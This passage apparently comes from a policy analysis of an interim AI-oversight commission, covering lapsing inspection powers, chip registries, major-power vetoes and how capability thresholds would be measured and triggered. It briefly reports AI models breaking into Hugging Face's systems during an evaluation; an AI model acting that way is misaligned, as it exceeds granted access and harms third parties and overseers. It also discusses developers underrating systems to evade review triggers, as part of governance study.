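The Commission could offer a registry, trained inspectors, interview procedures and perhaps the first sensors, but it would probably not have enough secure processors. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of these, designed for existing chips, could take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. They stress that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. The treaty would therefore have to begin with people inside data centres, which many companies and governments would dislike.

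The access powers would lapse at about the time the treaty took effect. If ratification slipped by a few months, seven members would have to renew them to keep the inspectors ready. They would probably agree, because the treaty would be so close. The four rules have a worse flaw, which is that none of them closes the Commission. Its research programme could continue beside the permanent organisation's own until seven members stopped it, so the founders would also need an end clause tied to the handover.

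#### No treaty arrives in ten years

The access powers would need four renewals to last the decade. If each vote had a 20 per cent risk of failure, the powers would have a 41 per cent chance of surviving (0.8^4). The research would face no scheduled vote. On the slower estimate, chip counters could be in wide use by the eighth year, but only if chipmakers had adopted them without a treaty requiring it.

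A lapse in the Commission's powers would hurt some tasks much more than others. A year's lapse would mostly just delay a laboratory's work. But if the chip registry stopped for a year, owners could sell or move chips without telling anyone, and the Commission would have to find them again when its powers returned. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new chips were tracked, only the existing stock would have to be searched for when an agreement begins. Every gap in the registry would add chips to that search, and searching is the method they expect to fail first.

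The rule on research has the opposite weakness. Six of the ten members could decide the programme was useless and still be unable to stop it. The threshold reviews might not help, because the third rule doesn't require members to decide anything. With tenfold growth every 13 months, they would meet about nine times in the decade, and the meetings could become as routine as the renewals of the peacekeeping force in Lebanon.

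#### One major power objects to renewal

If the United States alone voted against renewing the access powers, the other nine could outvote it but could not make it open its data centres. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article on how the two powers might control AI, cites a count of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. Without access to the United States, the Commission would have few of the most important systems to practise on.

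The objector could also stop paying. If it had supplied a quarter of the budget, each of the others would have to pay a third more to keep the research at the same size. That would be hard but feasible for a programme of laboratories and trials, and much less feasible for a global network of monitoring equipment.

Washington and Beijing might refuse to join unless each could veto renewals. A single objection would then end the Commission's access everywhere, even in countries that wanted it to continue, but the research and its staff would remain. That is better than what happened to the North Korea panel, which lost everything to one vote. The objector would also have less leverage, because the other members could reject its demands without risking the whole body. The split works best in this situation, although the Commission would then have few real sites at which to rehearse the inspections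 it was preparing for.

### Who decides that the threshold has been passed

The early review depends on a measurement, and developers could delay it by underrating their own systems, as they could with the thresholds in the leaders' call of September 2026. If a developer submitted a system that could handle tasks only half as long as its best one could, it would postpone a tenfold trigger by four months at the current estimated rate. By comparison, METR's 20 per cent correction would move the date by less than six weeks. A developer could also keep its best system for internal use and submit nothing.

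National testing institutes have less reason to hide a result, but their resources are uneven. According to Delo, the US Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while the British AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. In China several agencies share oversight, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' strongest models. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that Washington similarly depends on companies' assurances until it can test their systems itself.

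The Commission could run the tests, but a finding that AI had become much more capable would help justify its budget and renewing its powers. Separate teams chosen by different members could instead test the same system, and the median result would decide whether the trigger had been met. A dishonest team could then distort the result less, but every team would still need access to the right system and tasks hard enough to measure its capabilities.

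Members could disagree about which incidents count as serious, and might never hear of some, even though an incident may look easier to recognise than a capability. OpenAI has published an account of how its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to Delo, no US federal law requires companies to report such incidents to the government. A trigger based on voluntary reports would penalise companies for reporting, since those that stayed silent would avoid the review.

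Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in computing automatically trigger inspections. They argue that states often hesitate to request an inspection when a powerful country protects the suspect, so verification should not depend on a government's willingness to accuse. Data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services could trigger an inspection instead. The same data could also trigger the Commission's early review, and a developer would find these data harder to alter than a test score.

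A company could still divide its work among many sites, or run it at sites that do not report. The members would also have to renew the power to collect data, which lapses after two years under the second rule. Four members who wanted to avoid early reviews could therefore end the monitoring that might trigger them.
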